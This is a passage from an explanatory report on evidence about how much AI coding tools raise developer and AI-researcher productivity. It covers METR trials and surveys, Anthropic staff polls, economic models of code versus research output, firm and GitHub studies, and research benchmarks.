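The biggest problem was that a growing number of developers did not want to take part, because they would have to do half their work without AI. One participant in the first trial was torn when METR invited him back, because he wanted to help but also "really" liked using AI. The developers who expect to gain the most from AI have the most reason to avoid a trial that randomly takes it away, so their gains are missing from the average.

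METR had also cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour, which gave reluctant developers less reason to join. METR (2026) thinks developers refused mainly because they had higher expectations of AI, but that the lower pay probably contributed.

Developers who did join could still choose which tasks to submit, and between 30% and 50% told METR that they had held some back because they didn't want to do them without AI. One developer avoided submitting tasks that AI could finish in two hours but that would take him 20.

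How much AI speeds up a developer can depend heavily on the task. A hypothetical developer, Ben, has ten tasks. Eight are small fixes to code he knows well, where AI barely helps. The other two are new features, which AI helps him build in a third of the time.

| Ben's tasks | Hours each without AI | Hours each with AI | Total without AI | Total with AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 small fixes | 2 | 1.9 | 16 | 15.2 |
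| 2 new features | 6 | 2 | 12 | 4 |
| All 10 tasks | | | 28 | 19.2 |

AI would save Ben about 31% of his time across all ten tasks. METR's equation averages percentage changes, giving a small fix as much weight as a large feature, so it would give a saving of about 23% if he submitted them all. But Ben doesn't want to risk having to build the features by hand, so he submits only the eight fixes, and the trial finds a saving of 5%. The coin flips make the comparison fair only for the tasks that Ben submits.

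Some developers were also less likely to finish tasks that the coin flip assigned them to do without AI, and one finished none of them. If developers abandon the AI-free tasks that are going badly, the remaining ones make work without AI look faster than it is, and AI appears to save less time.

Selection probably affected the first trial as well. Ruby, a developer for the web forum LessWrong who took part, wrote in *I was one of the developers in the @METR_Evals study. Some thoughts* that he had held back tasks that seemed too important or daunting to do without AI, as well as large, open-ended projects that were hard to define as neat tasks. He had so few tasks that his result could have been anything from taking three times as long with AI to taking 40% less time. He found it plausible that AI had slowed him down in February 2025, but much harder to believe that the models available when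 he wrote the post would do so.

Agents also made it harder to measure how long tasks take. Suppose an agent works on one task for an hour while the developer works on another. If she records that hour for both tasks, it is counted twice, which makes AI look slower. If she records it only for her own task, the agent's task appears to take almost no time. METR considers this problem less severe than the missing people and tasks.

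For these reasons, METR thinks the measured time savings are probably a lower bound. It also notes that only a minority of developers and tasks seem to be missing from the trial, which limits the bias, though the missing developers may include the heaviest AI users. Researchers at AI companies are probably heavy users too, so the trial may be least informative about the people who matter most for AI progress.

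However, even a lower bound on the time AI saves can overstate its value. If Ben wouldn't have built his two features by hand, AI is worth less to him than the eight hours it saves on them. The same is true of the hours in the Codex record.

### How large the missing gains might be

METR published the data, so outsiders could look for signs of the missing gains in the tasks that remained. *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment*, a March 2026 blog post by TFD, estimated that AI saved 6% of developers' time across the whole sample. Before each coin flip, developers had forecast how long the task would take with and without AI. On tasks where they expected AI to save at least an hour, the measured saving was 12%, compared with 5% on the other tasks. The largest estimated saving for any one developer was 25%.

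The pattern supports METR's explanation, since people had the most reason to withhold the tasks they expected AI to help with most. But TFD chose the one-hour cutoff partly because it made the difference larger, and the post includes no estimate of how much of that difference could be due to chance.

TFD also made a rough adjustment for the missing data, assuming that half of the tasks and developers are missing and that the missing ones resemble the most favourable cases in the data. For tasks, TFD averaged the ordinary saving with one about seven percentage points higher (the gap between the two kinds of task). For developers, it averaged the ordinary saving with that of the developer who benefited most. Averaging the two results gives a time saving of about 20%, or 1.25 times the speed.

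TFD deliberately chose values that would produce a high number and does not offer it as a best guess. The true figure could still be higher. A task that takes two hours with AI and 20 without it is a saving of 90%, far larger than any saving in the adjustment, and no calculation based on the submitted tasks can show how common such cases are.

### Trials after the second one

METR is considering several new designs. Shorter, more intensive trials with higher pay might persuade developers to work without AI for a while. METR could also choose the tasks itself, which would prevent developers from withholding any, but would bring back the artificial tasks it had tried to avoid. Another option is to have each developer work entirely with AI or entirely without it. Developers would then have less reason to withhold particular tasks but even more reason to refuse to take part, and METR would need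 more participants to detect an effect of the same size. METR does not appear to have published results from a redesigned trial yet.

*(Im)Paired Programming* (2026) reports experiments with a newer kind of tool, a coding agent, on set tasks. Programmers who used the agent did better on the initial task but understood the resulting code less well. When they later had to extend that code without the agent, they were no more accurate than programmers who had worked without one from the start. They still preferred using the agent. A trial that measures only the time spent on the first task would miss any time programmers lose later because they don't understand their own code.

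A larger but non-randomized study, *Artificial Intelligence in the Firm* (Chen and Stratton, 2026), compared 718 companies that adopted AI coding tools at different times. Both assistants and agents raised coding productivity, but the companies' software output did not rise as much. With agents, reviews took longer and more changes needed revision. Companies chose when to adopt the tools, so early adopters may have differed from the rest in ways that also affected their output.

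## How much faster do technical workers say they are, and are they right?

Surveys don't require anyone to work without AI, which is the requirement that spoiled METR's second trial. They are also cheap and easy for AI companies to run among their own staff. But respondents have to compare their work with what they would have done without AI, and the developers in METR's first trial thought AI had made them faster when it had made them slower.

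### What 349 technical workers reported

Between February and April 2026, METR surveyed 349 technical workers, including 129 academics and PhD students, 87 software engineers, 71 researchers, and 48 founders and managers. On average, they had been programming for 12 years but had used coding agents for only seven months.

METR asked about speed and value separately. For speed, it asked how much longer people's tasks would have taken without AI. For value, it asked how many months people would have needed without AI to deliver work as valuable as last month's, and what fraction of the value they would have produced without it. It also asked how many copies of them, with the same skills but no AI, their team would need to hire to replace them. "Value" meant whatever the respondents, their teams or their leaders would find valuable.

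The median respondent reported working 3 times as fast with AI. The median reported gain in value was smaller, between 1.4 and 2 times depending on the question. METR also asked one of the value questions about other years. The median answers were 1.3 times for March 2025, 2 times for March 2026 and 2.5 times for March 2027. Respondents remembered a rise of about half over the past year and expected a rise of a quarter over the next.

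The respondents are not a representative sample. METR found them through GitHub, academic directories, its own staff and their contacts, and the social network X. Only about 2% of the people it emailed responded, and those who did may have had unusually strong views about AI. Respondents who used AI more, or who used Claude Code or Codex, reported larger gains in value, so researchers at AI companies might report larger gains than this group did.

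METR checked whether people's answers were consistent. Someone who says they would have needed two months without AI to match last month's work should also say they would have produced half the value without it, but answers to those two questions differed noticeably. METR also saw no clear sign that numbers were higher for copies than for months, which it had expected because several people sharing one job lose time coordinating. Overall, the value answers were moderately correlated.

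METR also gave each respondent points for suspicious answers, such as reporting activities that added up to far more than 100% of their working time. About two thirds gave at least one such answer, but METR removed only the ten people with more than five points. A different cutoff would leave most of the main results unchanged, although it could shift the median for speed. These checks can catch careless answers, but a person who consistently overestimates AI's help would pass them all.

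### Why speed can overstate value

Suppose Ana, a researcher, works a 40-hour week and spends 38 hours on research that AI doesn't speed up. In the other two hours, a coding agent helps her build a dashboard, an interactive page of charts for her data. Building it by hand would have taken her 40 hours, so she built it 20 times faster.

Without AI, everything she did that week would have taken 78 hours, so she can truthfully say that AI made her 1.95 times as fast. But she would never have spent a whole week on a dashboard. If the dashboard is worth as much to her as three hours of research, she produced the equivalent of 41 hours of her old work in 40 hours, a 2.5% gain in value.

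In earlier research, METR (2026) distinguished three ways to measure the benefit. "Uplift on old tasks" takes the work a person did before AI and compares how long it took then with how long it takes now. "Uplift on new tasks" takes the work the person chooses now and compares how long it would take without AI with how long it takes with it. The gain in value lies between the two:

uplift on old tasks ≤ uplift in value ≤ uplift on new tasks

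The measure based on old tasks is too low because it ignores the benefit of switching to work that AI has made faster. The measure based on new tasks is too high because it counts all the time that work would have taken by hand, even though the person would never have done it by hand. For Ana, the old-task measure gives 1, the new-task measure gives 1.95, and the correct figure is 1.025.

The gap can be large even without a pointless dashboard. In one of METR's examples, an engineer splits an eight-hour day equally between writing documents and writing pull requests. A document always takes an hour, while a pull request takes five hours by hand and one with AI. METR assumes that the value of her day is the square root of the product of the two counts, so she needs some of each.

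| | Before AI | With AI |
|---|---|---|
| Documents per day | 4 | 4 |
| Pull requests per day | 0.8 | 4 |
| Value of the day | 1.8 | 4 |

With AI, her old workload would take 4.8 hours instead of 8, an uplift of 1.67. Her new workload takes 8 hours with AI and would take 24 without it, an uplift of 3. The value of her work rises 2.24-fold. If a survey asked how much more productive AI made her, she could defend any of these three figures.

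The ordering comes from the economics of price indices, where the same problem arises because people change what they buy when prices change. The ordering assumes that people know where AI helps and choose their tasks accordingly. If they misjudge where AI helps, the order can reverse.

METR uses the term "Cadillac tasks" for low-value work that people take on only because AI made it quick. *LLM Time-Saving and Demand Theory* (Cunningham, 2026) compares this kind of AI help to cutting the price of a Cadillac to that of a Toyota. Someone who would have bought a Toyota now gets a better car, but hasn't saved the old price of a Cadillac. In Cunningham's own example, he spends five minutes a day using ChatGPT for literature reviews that would take him eight hours by hand. He appears to fit 16 hours of work into an eight-hour day, but he thinks his real gain is much smaller.

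Cunningham and Whitfill (2026) show in *Formal Uplift* that when people take on tasks only because AI has made them faster, the speedup on those tasks can overstate the gain in value by any factor. One of the two researchers started building personal apps when Claude Opus 4.5 could produce a working one from a single request. This saved him months of work per app, but he had built almost none before. That suggests the apps weren't worth months of his time, though they could still have been worth days or weeks. Other new tasks may be valuable work that nobody could have attempted before AI.

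The limited evidence suggests that people often use AI for work they would otherwise have skipped. METR (2026) studied 5,305 Claude Code sessions by seven of its technical staff in January 2026. Much as in Epoch AI's Codex study, an AI judge estimated how long the work would have taken by hand, and METR divided that by the time the staff had actually spent. The ratio ranged from about 1.5 to 13, depending on the person. But of the eight pull requests METR examined from one staff member, 3.5 were work that person wouldn't have done without AI, and these made up about 47% of the estimated manual time. In an internal survey at Anthropic, staff estimated that they wouldn't have done 27% of their Claude-assisted work without Claude.

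For this reason, METR treats its range as a rough upper limit on the true productivity gain. The range also leaves out time spent without Claude Code, such as meetings, where AI may have helped much less.

In the larger survey, respondents put the gain at 3 times for speed and 1.4 to 2 times for value, a smaller gap than METR expected. METR had imagined academics building small websites that would have taken them 30 times as long without AI. Four hours of such work in a 40-hour week would produce a speed figure of at least 3.9. Perhaps people do less of this work than METR thought, or respondents left it out when they answered. Some may also have answered the value questions with speed in mind, which would make even the value figures too high.

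### Anthropic's staff polls

The best-known company figure comes from a March 2026 poll of 130 people on Anthropic's research teams. The median respondent estimated that they produced about 4 times as much output with Claude Mythos Preview as they would have without any AI model. Anthropic asked them to consider the kinds of projects they would have worked on anyway, which should exclude Ana's dashboard. If respondents had followed that instruction and judged correctly, METR's ordering would imply that the value of their work rose at least fourfold.

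Neither condition is safe to assume. METR suspects that people who answer Anthropic's surveys think of the tasks they do now, including those they took on because of AI. Anthropic expected the true gain to be "somewhat lower" than 4 times. It acknowledged that many respondents may not have thought carefully about biases or the exact definition, and that METR had found that developers tend to overestimate how much AI helps them. It still considered the general claim plausible and thought a significant fraction of its technical staff were doing their core work several times faster.

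Anthropic's system card for Claude Mythos Preview, a report on the model's testing and safety, gives a geometric mean of about 4 times for what appears to be the same poll and describes the answers as widely spread. A geometric mean gives less weight to very high answers than an ordinary average does. For answers of 2 and 16, it is about 5.7 instead of 9. Anthropic did not claim that research as a whole was moving 4 times as fast, since experiments still need compute.

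Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* suggests a concrete way to interpret the fourfold figure. If the gain were fourfold, Anthropic should be equally willing to keep AI or trade it for technical staff who could each do four hours of work in every hour. The comparison covers everything the company values, so it would reveal if the gain came mostly from low-value work such as dashboards. Anyone who finds the trade obviously attractive must think that AI's contribution is less than fourfold.

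Earlier polls were much smaller. For the system card of Claude Opus 4.6, the model before Mythos Preview, 16 people estimated productivity gains of between 30% and 700%, with a mean of 152%, or about 2.5 times the output. If only one person answered 700%, leaving out that answer would reduce the mean gain to about 115%. The rise from 2.5 to 4 between the two models may therefore partly reflect who answered and how Anthropic averaged the results.

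Anthropic also asked 18 people about the strengths and weaknesses of Mythos Preview. One thought it could already replace an entry-level researcher or engineer. Four gave it a 50% chance of reaching that level after three months of work on the software around it. Anthropic suspected that these numbers would fall if it discussed the question with the respondents, as happened with the previous model.

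In the first weeks of internal use, some people also claimed that Mythos Preview had independently made a major research contribution. Anthropic followed up on each claim and found that the contribution was real, but smaller than or different from what people had first thought. In some cases, the model had reliably carried out an approach that a person had specified. Anthropic checked only the positive claims, so it would have missed any contributions that staff had underrated.

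### How far to trust the answers

METR's staff reported the smallest gains in value of any group in its survey. Knowing about the earlier trial may have made them more realistic or too cautious, or their work may benefit less from AI. METR leans weakly towards thinking its staff were more realistic, which would mean that other respondents overestimated their gains.

Several METR staff estimated how much faster they had worked with Claude Code over a few days, and all gave lower numbers than the AI judge's estimates from the Claude Code records implied. The staff may well have been closer to the truth, because in a separate comparison of 34 work samples, the judge usually gave longer estimates than people did of how long the work would take by hand.

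METR also reviewed the seven people who had claimed at least a tenfold gain on two or more value questions. It could see public results from two of them and was confident that both had overstated the value. Two others described abilities that didn't match METR's impression of what agents could do. A fifth did seem to have agents doing an impressive amount of productive work, though METR suspected that the gain was in speed or quantity rather than value. The last two had given too little information to judge. These cases are a reason to distrust the extreme answers, but they have little effect on the median, which would be the same if all seven had claimed a threefold gain.

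A better test of the typical answer would compare people's estimates with measurements of the same work. METR knows of only one study that has done this, its own 2025 trial, in which developers overestimated their speed by a factor of about 1.5. If the survey's respondents made an error of the same size, their reported threefold gain in speed would be about twofold, and a reported twofold gain in value would be about 1.3-fold. These figures are only illustrative, because the trial tested older tools on one kind of work and people may have become better judges since then.

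The survey's answer for March 2025 adds to the doubt, because the recalled gain of 1.3 times is close to what the trial's developers believed at about that date, when AI was slowing them down. But if people exaggerate by the same factor every year, the rise from 1.3 to 2 is still informative, because dividing one figure by the other cancels the error. The rise would then mean that AI increased the value of people's work by about half within a year.

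The earlier figure comes from memory, and people who know that AI has improved may remember it as less useful than they thought it was at the time. Anthropic's *Claude at Work Survey* also relied on memory. Staff reported what share of their work had involved AI 12 months earlier by choosing from bands of 20 percentage points, so someone who had never used AI and someone who had used it for 15% of their work would have given the same answer. METR hopes to survey the same people repeatedly, which would replace memories with answers given at the time and allow it to compare people's forecasts with what they later report.

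Surveys generally show larger gains than experiments, but part of the difference may reflect real improvement in the tools. Most of the relevant experiments used tools from 2024 or earlier, while most of the surveys date from 2025 or later, when agents could do much more on their own. METR thinks medians as high as those in its survey are plausible, though people might give lower answers if they thought about the questions longer. The 1.4 to 2 times gains in value are more believable estimates of what AI adds than the threefold gain in speed, because for value, respondents were at least asked to discount work that hardly matters.

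METR also asked how much pay people would give up to keep their AI tools for a month, and the median answer was 29% of salary. If pay exactly matched the value of a person's work, 29% would be a fair price for tools that made the work about 1.4 times as valuable, which is the low end of the survey's range. But employers receive much of the benefit when their staff produce more, so an employee might offer less than the tools are worth. METR considers this evidence weak for other reasons too. It used Claude Opus 4.6 to estimate salaries from people's employers and locations, and some respondents offered more than their entire estimated pay.

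The developers who stayed out of METR's second trial gave up real pay to keep using AI. This is good evidence that they valued the tools, though this may have been partly because AI made their work more pleasant. For its next survey, METR suggests actually taking AI away from some respondents for a month, so that they have a reason to name an honest price. It also suggests asking what employers would pay and how much people would give up for other useful tools. For surveys inside AI companies, it recommends asking managers or productivity researchers how much more value the staff produce, since they may judge this more objectively than the staff themselves.

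## How much more research does more code produce?

Surveys depend on people judging their own work. In July 2026, Kwa tried instead to estimate researcher uplift from the 8-fold growth in code per person at Anthropic. He concluded that research per person had probably more than doubled, with a best guess of about 2.5 times as much. His note gives only his own view, and others at METR disagree with it. He had Claude check the mathematics, but no other person checked it.

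### From 8 times the code to 2.8 times the research

His simplest model has two inputs: code, and everything else a researcher does, such as thinking, writing and talking to colleagues. Economists call it a Cobb-Douglas function:

research value = code^β × other work^(1 − β)

Here β is the share of working time that researchers spent on coding before AI. Kwa sets it at one half, roughly the median of the values people told him were reasonable. If code grows 8-fold and other work stays the same, research value grows by a factor of 8^0.5, or about 2.83.

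Taking the square root means that each additional batch of code adds less research value than the one before. The second batch adds 41% as much as the first, and the eighth adds 18%.

The result depends heavily on β, the share of researchers' time that coding used to take. Eight times the code would imply an uplift of 1.9 if that share was 30% and 4.3 if it was 70%. Kwa says he is very unsure of the true share but keeps it at one half throughout, so all his ranges understate his uncertainty.

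### Why the estimate stays near 2.8

The simple model also fixes how well extra code can make up for a lack of other work. Kwa's general model lets this vary through the elasticity of substitution, σ, which measures how strongly people shift towards one kind of work when it becomes faster relative to another. In the simple model σ is 1, and researchers keep spending half their time on coding even as it gets faster. If σ is below 1, code and other work are complements. Extra code is then of little use without more of the other work, so researchers who code faster spend less time coding. If σ is above 1, the two are substitutes. Extra code can then more easily make up for a lack of other work, so researchers who code faster spend more time coding.

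If g is the coding uplift and M is the growth in code, the researcher uplift U follows from two equations:

U = [β × g^(σ−1) + (1 − β)]^(1/(σ−1))

M = g^σ / U^(σ−1)

Outsiders don't know g, but they do know that M is 8. For each value of σ, the equations then have one solution:

| Elasticity of substitution | Coding uplift | Share of time now spent coding | Researcher uplift |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | about 114 | 3.5% | 2.56 |
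| 0.5 | 23.3 | 17% | 2.75 |
| 1 | 8 | 50% | 2.83 |
| 2 | 4.8 | 83% | 2.91 |
| 3 | 4.2 | 95% | 3.07 |

Eight times as much code leads to almost the same total research whether the elasticity is 0.5 or 2. With an elasticity of 0.5, researchers cut the share of their time spent coding from 50% to 17%, so they must code about 23 times faster to produce that much code. Most of the extra code adds little, but the time they save lets them do about 1.7 times as much of everything else. With an elasticity of 2, each extra line is worth more, so they spend 83% of their time coding. They then need to code only 4.8 times faster, but they do only a third as much other work.

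The close match is partly luck. Near σ = 1, the effect of changing σ is proportional to −ln M + (ln M)²/2, which is zero when M is e², or about 7.4, and Anthropic's figure is close to that.

The 8-fold growth in code also limits how complementary coding and other research work can be. If research needed the two in fixed proportions, people who had spent half their time on each could at most double their output of both, even if coding took no time. Kwa doubts that the elasticity of substitution is below 0.5, because he finds it hard to believe that Anthropic's staff code more than 23 times faster or spend less than 17% of their time coding. Anthropic could test this by measuring how its researchers spend their time.

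AI probably speeds up writing a quick script more than writing code for a large training run, where mistakes are expensive. Kwa therefore also tried a version that separates low-stakes from high-stakes code and assumes the speedup on high-stakes code is the cube root of the speedup on low-stakes code. For example, if AI makes someone 27 times faster at writing low-stakes code, it makes them 3 times faster at writing high-stakes code. He assumed that low-stakes code took between 30% and 90% of coding time before AI. The uplift then falls to between 2.3 and 2.7, because a larger share of the new code is low-stakes code, which is less valuable.

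This version appears to contain a small mistake. Its formula for how researchers divide their coding time is consistent with its formula for the value of their code only if low-stakes work started at exactly half of coding time. Making the two formulas consistent moves the range to about 2.4 to 2.8, which doesn't change the conclusion.

### What the extra lines are worth

The bigger problem is that AI may write more lines to do the same job. In METR's first randomized trial, ten developers added about 1.83 times as many lines on tasks where they could use AI as on tasks where they couldn't (95% confidence interval 1.22 to 2.57). Dividing Anthropic's figure of 8 times as much code by 1.83 leaves about 4.4 times as much. The version with two kinds of code then gives an uplift of 1.8 to 2.1. Kwa calls the 1.83 "sketchy" because it comes from so few people using much older models.

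He thinks the timing of the growth limits how much of it wordier code can explain. Code per person at Anthropic was 2.5 times the old level in late 2025, 5.8 times in early 2026 and 8 times in the second quarter. AI already wrote most of the code by late 2025, and the newer models don't seem much wordier than the ones before them. Even if all of the first rise were padding, code per person would still have grown 3.2-fold from then on, which implies an uplift of 1.8 in the simple model. But code could become more bloated once researchers no longer have time to read it.

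Some of the new code may also be barely useful. Kwa's examples from METR include a diagram of how a project's tasks depend on one another, a web page for following long agent runs, and a full rework of a project's statistics for a single check. In his general model, extra code already becomes less valuable, but people may write more low-value code than the model predicts.

He does offer a minimum value for such code. Suppose AI makes someone 25 times faster at writing it. In an hour, she can either produce low-value code that would have taken her 25 hours by hand or write important code by hand. If it is sensible for her to choose the low-value code, the amount she could have written by hand in an hour must be worth at least 4% of an hour of important code, which is a very low minimum.

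Kwa's method treats the way people spend their time as a sign of what is valuable, so it fails if they code because they enjoy it. Writing code with AI can be fun, and the developers in METR's first trial kept using AI while it slowed them down. Kwa expects this error to grow as the tools improve.

Nate Rush, who co-authored METR's trials, agreed that a twofold uplift was plausible but thought Kwa had concluded too much from one metric. Rush argued that if AI code is 1.5 times as long as it needs to be and about half of it is nearly worthless, Anthropic has only around 2.5 times as much real code. The simple model then gives an uplift of about 1.6. Rush also worried that the average per contributor could change without any researcher becoming more productive, for instance if sales staff have started to code or occasional contributors have stopped.

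Other errors would make the estimate too low. All of Kwa's versions assume that AI helps only with code. If AI also made other work 1.3 times as productive, the simple model would give 3.2 instead of 2.8. Some of the most valuable help also adds hardly any lines of code. When a routine upgrade at Anthropic began crashing tens of thousands of training jobs, Claude traced the problem to a single debugging setting in about two hours, which would normally take two or three days.

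Kwa concludes that an uplift below 2 would require very large effects from wordy, useless or recreational code, and little help with anything else. But modest corrections of each kind multiply, as Rush's example shows, bringing the estimate to roughly 1.6 to 2.1. This range is close to the gains in value that technical workers reported to METR and well below the fourfold gain that Anthropic's staff estimated.

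### A company that doubled its pull requests

Kwa's calculation shows what uplift would be consistent with the growth in code, but it has no comparison group. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) comes closer to providing one. It followed 802 developers at an ordinary software company from January 2024 to April 2026. In June 2025, the company's chief technology officer set a goal of using AI to double productivity within a year, measured by merged pull requests per engineer.

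The average active developer opened 21.2 pull requests a month in early 2025 and 44.3 in April 2026, 2.09 times as many. The company's own measure, which counts only merged requests and includes engineers who produced none, rose 2.31-fold.

These totals also reflect everything else that changed at the company. To isolate the effect of AI, He and colleagues measured how each developer's output changed after they started using AI tools, and compared this with the change over the same months among coworkers whose use stayed the same. Output rose by about 12% when a developer started using the tools and kept rising as they used them more. At the level of use in April 2026, the main estimate was a 1.46-fold increase.

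The comparison measures the effect of AI only if adopters' output would otherwise have changed in the same way as their colleagues'. Adopters' output was flat before they started using the tools, which supports that assumption. But they chose when to start and how much to use AI, and productive people may use it more. Estimates of the average effect of adoption range from 14% to 42%, depending on the statistical method. The comparison could also miss some of the benefit, because it counts any improvement that everyone shared in a given month as a company-wide trend, not as an effect of AI.

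He and colleagues found that the median pull request grew from 35 to 61 lines, which suggests that developers did not respond to having a public target by splitting their work into smaller pieces. Features and bug fixes increased faster than pull requests overall, and extra working days explained at most a fifth of the gain. He and colleagues acknowledge that these results don't show how much the added code was worth. The longer pull requests may also partly reflect wordier AI code.

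By the end, the company had labelled about 90% of its pull requests as AI-authored. Yet the average developer changed only about 2.4 times as many lines as before, compared with 8 times as many at Anthropic, although the two companies count lines differently.

The number of pull requests tripled while the number of reviewers grew by half, so the average reviewer handled twice as many. The share of pull requests that received a written comment from a human reviewer fell from about 39% to 21%, while automated reviews became far more common. The share of pull requests that undid earlier changes did not rise, which is evidence against a sudden drop in quality, but this measure could miss problems that take longer to appear.

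### 8 times the lines, 20% more releases

The company's records stop at merged code. *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* (Demirer, Musolff and Yang, 2026) also covers whether developers released software and whether people used it. The study combines public records on more than 100,000 developers on GitHub with Microsoft's data on who used its AI tools.

They matched each developer who adopted a tool with one who had been similarly active exactly a year earlier. Developers from the same year would have made a poor comparison, because some were probably using AI without leaving a public trace. The table shows the average change in each developer's output 21 to 30 weeks after adoption.

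| Output | Autocomplete | Agents working alongside the developer |
|---|---|---|
| Lines of code changed | +228% | +741% |
| Files changed | +51% | +187% |
| Commits | +36% | +109% |
| Pull requests | +11% | +65% |
| Projects worked on | +14% | +26% |
| Releases | +10% | +20% |

With autocomplete, both kinds of agent and their effects added together, commits rose by 180%, projects by 50% and releases by 30%.

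The 741% increase means 8.4 times as many lines, very close to Anthropic's figure. Kwa's simple model would give an uplift of 2.9 for that increase, but these developers opened only 1.65 times as many pull requests and made 1.2 times as many releases. Wordier code could explain part of why commits grew less than lines, but it can't easily explain why releases grew even less, since a release counts as one however long its code is.

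A count of releases can miss increases in value, because a project that publishes an update every month might put twice as many improvements into each one without changing the count. The averages also give occasional programmers as much weight as full-time professionals. Agents raised commits by 62% among the most active quarter of developers, compared with 217% among the least active.

People may also adopt a tool just as they begin a busy period, which would exaggerate the tool's effect. Demirer and colleagues checked this with two products that contain no AI. Developers who took out a paid GitHub subscription soon returned to their usual output, while those who adopted Docker, a tool for packaging software, still made 23% more commits months later. Even if that 23% was entirely due to busy periods, it is much smaller than the effect of AI agents. But a comparison with the previous year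 can't separate the effect of AI from that of anything else that changed for everyone between the two years.

Demirer and colleagues fitted a model to explain why the gains shrink. In it, each stage combines the previous stage's output with human effort. The elasticity of substitution that best matched the autocomplete results was 0.25, below the 0.5 that Kwa considers the lowest plausible value. With their numbers, unlimited code would raise the next stage's output by only about 59% if people put no more effort into that stage.

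The two elasticities measure different things because Kwa's researchers can spend the time they save on other work, while Demirer and colleagues hold effort at the later stages fixed. If σ were 0.25 in Kwa's model, the uplift would still be about 2.5, but only because researchers would be coding about 270 times faster and spending less than 2% of their time coding. So the disagreement is mostly about whether people can use the time they save on coding to do more of everything else. The GitHub results suggest that this is harder than Kwa assumes, although agents increased the number of files, commits and pull requests by more than the autocomplete model predicted. Demirer and colleagues take the larger increase as a sign that agents have begun to help with the later stages too.

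Demirer and colleagues also found that the number of new iPhone apps rose from 30,000 to 50,000 a month before coding agents spread to about 100,000 in April 2026. But ratings in the apps' first three months did not increase overall, and the share of new iPhone apps with fewer than ten ratings after three months grew from about 79% to 86%. Downloads of new software in the Android and Chrome stores did not rise either. These are simple trends with no comparison group, and people have limited time for apps. The researchers can't tell whether the new apps are worse or people just haven't discovered them yet.

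### Are AI companies like ordinary software firms?

Downloads are a poor measure of AI research, because an experiment can succeed without any customers and a researcher can settle a question with a script that runs once. Demirer and colleagues also did not study software that companies build for their own use, which includes most of the code that AI researchers write.

AI companies may also get more from the tools, partly because much research code is new. At the company that He and colleagues studied, adopting AI raised output by 44% in newer code but only 12% in code from before 2022, and the smaller gain could be due to chance. AI companies can also use their best models before anyone else. But He and colleagues regard the company as an unusually favourable case, because it encouraged AI use and put no limit on spending. Its estimated gain of 1.46 times is therefore probably too high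 for the software industry, but could still be too low for an AI company.

The clearest similarity is the shortage of human attention. Anthropic reports that its staff now come up with far more ideas, tools and simulations than they can pursue. Kwa's formula doesn't account for research that stalls until someone notices it or decides what to do next.

Public code from AI developers shows a milder version of the problem. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) examined more than 2,000 open-source projects from 224 organizations, most of them prominent AI developers. By the end of the study period, at least 17% of pull requests contained traceable AI-written code. People other than the author reviewed about 80% of pull requests with no sign of AI, and the rate was typically about 8 percentage points lower for AI-assisted ones. That gap disappeared when the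 analysis weighted the results by contributor, so it may reflect the habits of a few very active people. Visible AI use in these projects is much lower than AI use inside Anthropic, and review may not yet be a serious constraint for them.

Companies can also change how they work. In *AI boosts worker productivity — but does that translate to final outputs?*, Demirer told Eastwood that the bottlenecks partly reflect ways of working designed before AI. He suggested smaller teams and more people on the later stages of a project. An AI company that reorganized this way could keep more of the gain from faster coding than the GitHub developers did. To tell whether a company has kept more of the gain, outsiders would need to know how many useful experiments its researchers complete, as well as how many lines of code they merge.

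## How well do AI systems do AI research when tested?

AI companies and outside groups have also tested AI systems directly on research tasks. The systems do best when someone else has set the goal and a computer can score the result. They are less reliable at deciding what to try next. The evidence on how well they choose worthwhile problems is mostly researchers' own impressions.

### Making training code run faster

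Every time it releases a model, Anthropic repeats a test of how much Claude can speed up a program that trains a small language model. The faster version must still pass the same correctness checks. Claude rewrites the code, runs it, times it and tries again.

In May 2025, Claude Opus 4 made the program about 3 times as fast on average. Clark, an Anthropic co-founder, lists the later results in *Automating AI Research*: 16.5 times for Claude Opus 4.5 in November 2025, 30 times for Opus 4.6 in February 2026 and 52 times for Claude Mythos Preview in April. Anthropic estimates that a skilled person would need four to eight hours to make the program 4 times as fast.

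Speedups multiply, so Claude's 52-fold speedup is slightly less than three fourfold speedups in a row. Dividing 52 by 4 therefore doesn't show that Claude is 13 times as good as a person. A person who kept improving the program at the same rate would reach a 52-fold speedup in about 11 to 23 hours, though it would probably take longer because later gains are usually harder to find.

The size of the speedup also depends on how inefficient the program was originally. A wasteful program can become 52 times faster, but software that specialists have already optimized has much less room to improve. Anthropic warns against treating the result as a real-world training speedup and considers it more informative to compare models with each other and with a person on the same task. The rise from a 3-fold to a 52-fold speedup is good evidence that Claude got much better at this kind of work, but little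 evidence of how much cheaper Claude makes training its successor.

Clark describes similar progress on other tests with a fixed goal. In CORE-Bench, an AI system gets the code and data behind a published paper and has to reproduce the results. The best score on the hardest tasks rose from about 21.5% in September 2024 to 95.5% in December 2025, when one of the benchmark's creators declared it solved. On MLE-bench, which uses 75 past data science competitions, the best score rose from 16.9% in October 2024 to 64.4% in February 2026.

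PostTrainBench compares AI agents with a stronger human baseline, the work of professional AI developers. The agents further train small, openly available language models to do better on particular benchmarks. By April 2026, the best agents scored between 25% and 28%, while the developers' own tuned versions of the same models scored 51%.

### Improving code that people have already optimized

In July, METR (2026) tested how much further AI agents could speed up a program that people had already spent two years speeding up. The program comes from the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model to a fixed level of accuracy as quickly as possible on the same hardware. Between May 2024 and April 2026, contributors cut the time from about 45 minutes to under two minutes, in 82 steps. The training runs are far smaller than those at AI companies, but some of the contest's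 ideas have spread. AI developers now widely use Muon, a method for adjusting a model during training that was invented for the speedrun.

METR first estimated how much human work a further gain takes. Two leading contributors recalled spending about 142 hours on six records that together improved the speed by 9.8%, or about 14 hours for each 1%. An AI judge used the code and discussions to estimate the hours spent on every record. METR raised the judge's estimates by 58% because they were too low for the six records that the contributors described. The adjusted estimates came to about 16 hours for each 1%, or roughly $2,500 at $150 an hour.

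The true figure could be much higher, because contributors spent most of their time on failed ideas, which leave little trace in the final code. The estimate also excludes the research papers they drew on and their background thinking, which one of the two contributors put at about 500 hours over a year.

METR then gave six AI models up to $10,000 each, including the cost of chips for experiments, and let them work alone for up to five days. They started from the record of March 2026, when training took about 86 seconds. All of them seemed to make progress, but training times vary randomly from run to run. When METR timed the solutions again, the gains from GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 disappeared. The best two models did improve on the record, Claude Opus 4.8 by about 1.5%, or 1.3 seconds, and GPT-5.5 by about 1%.

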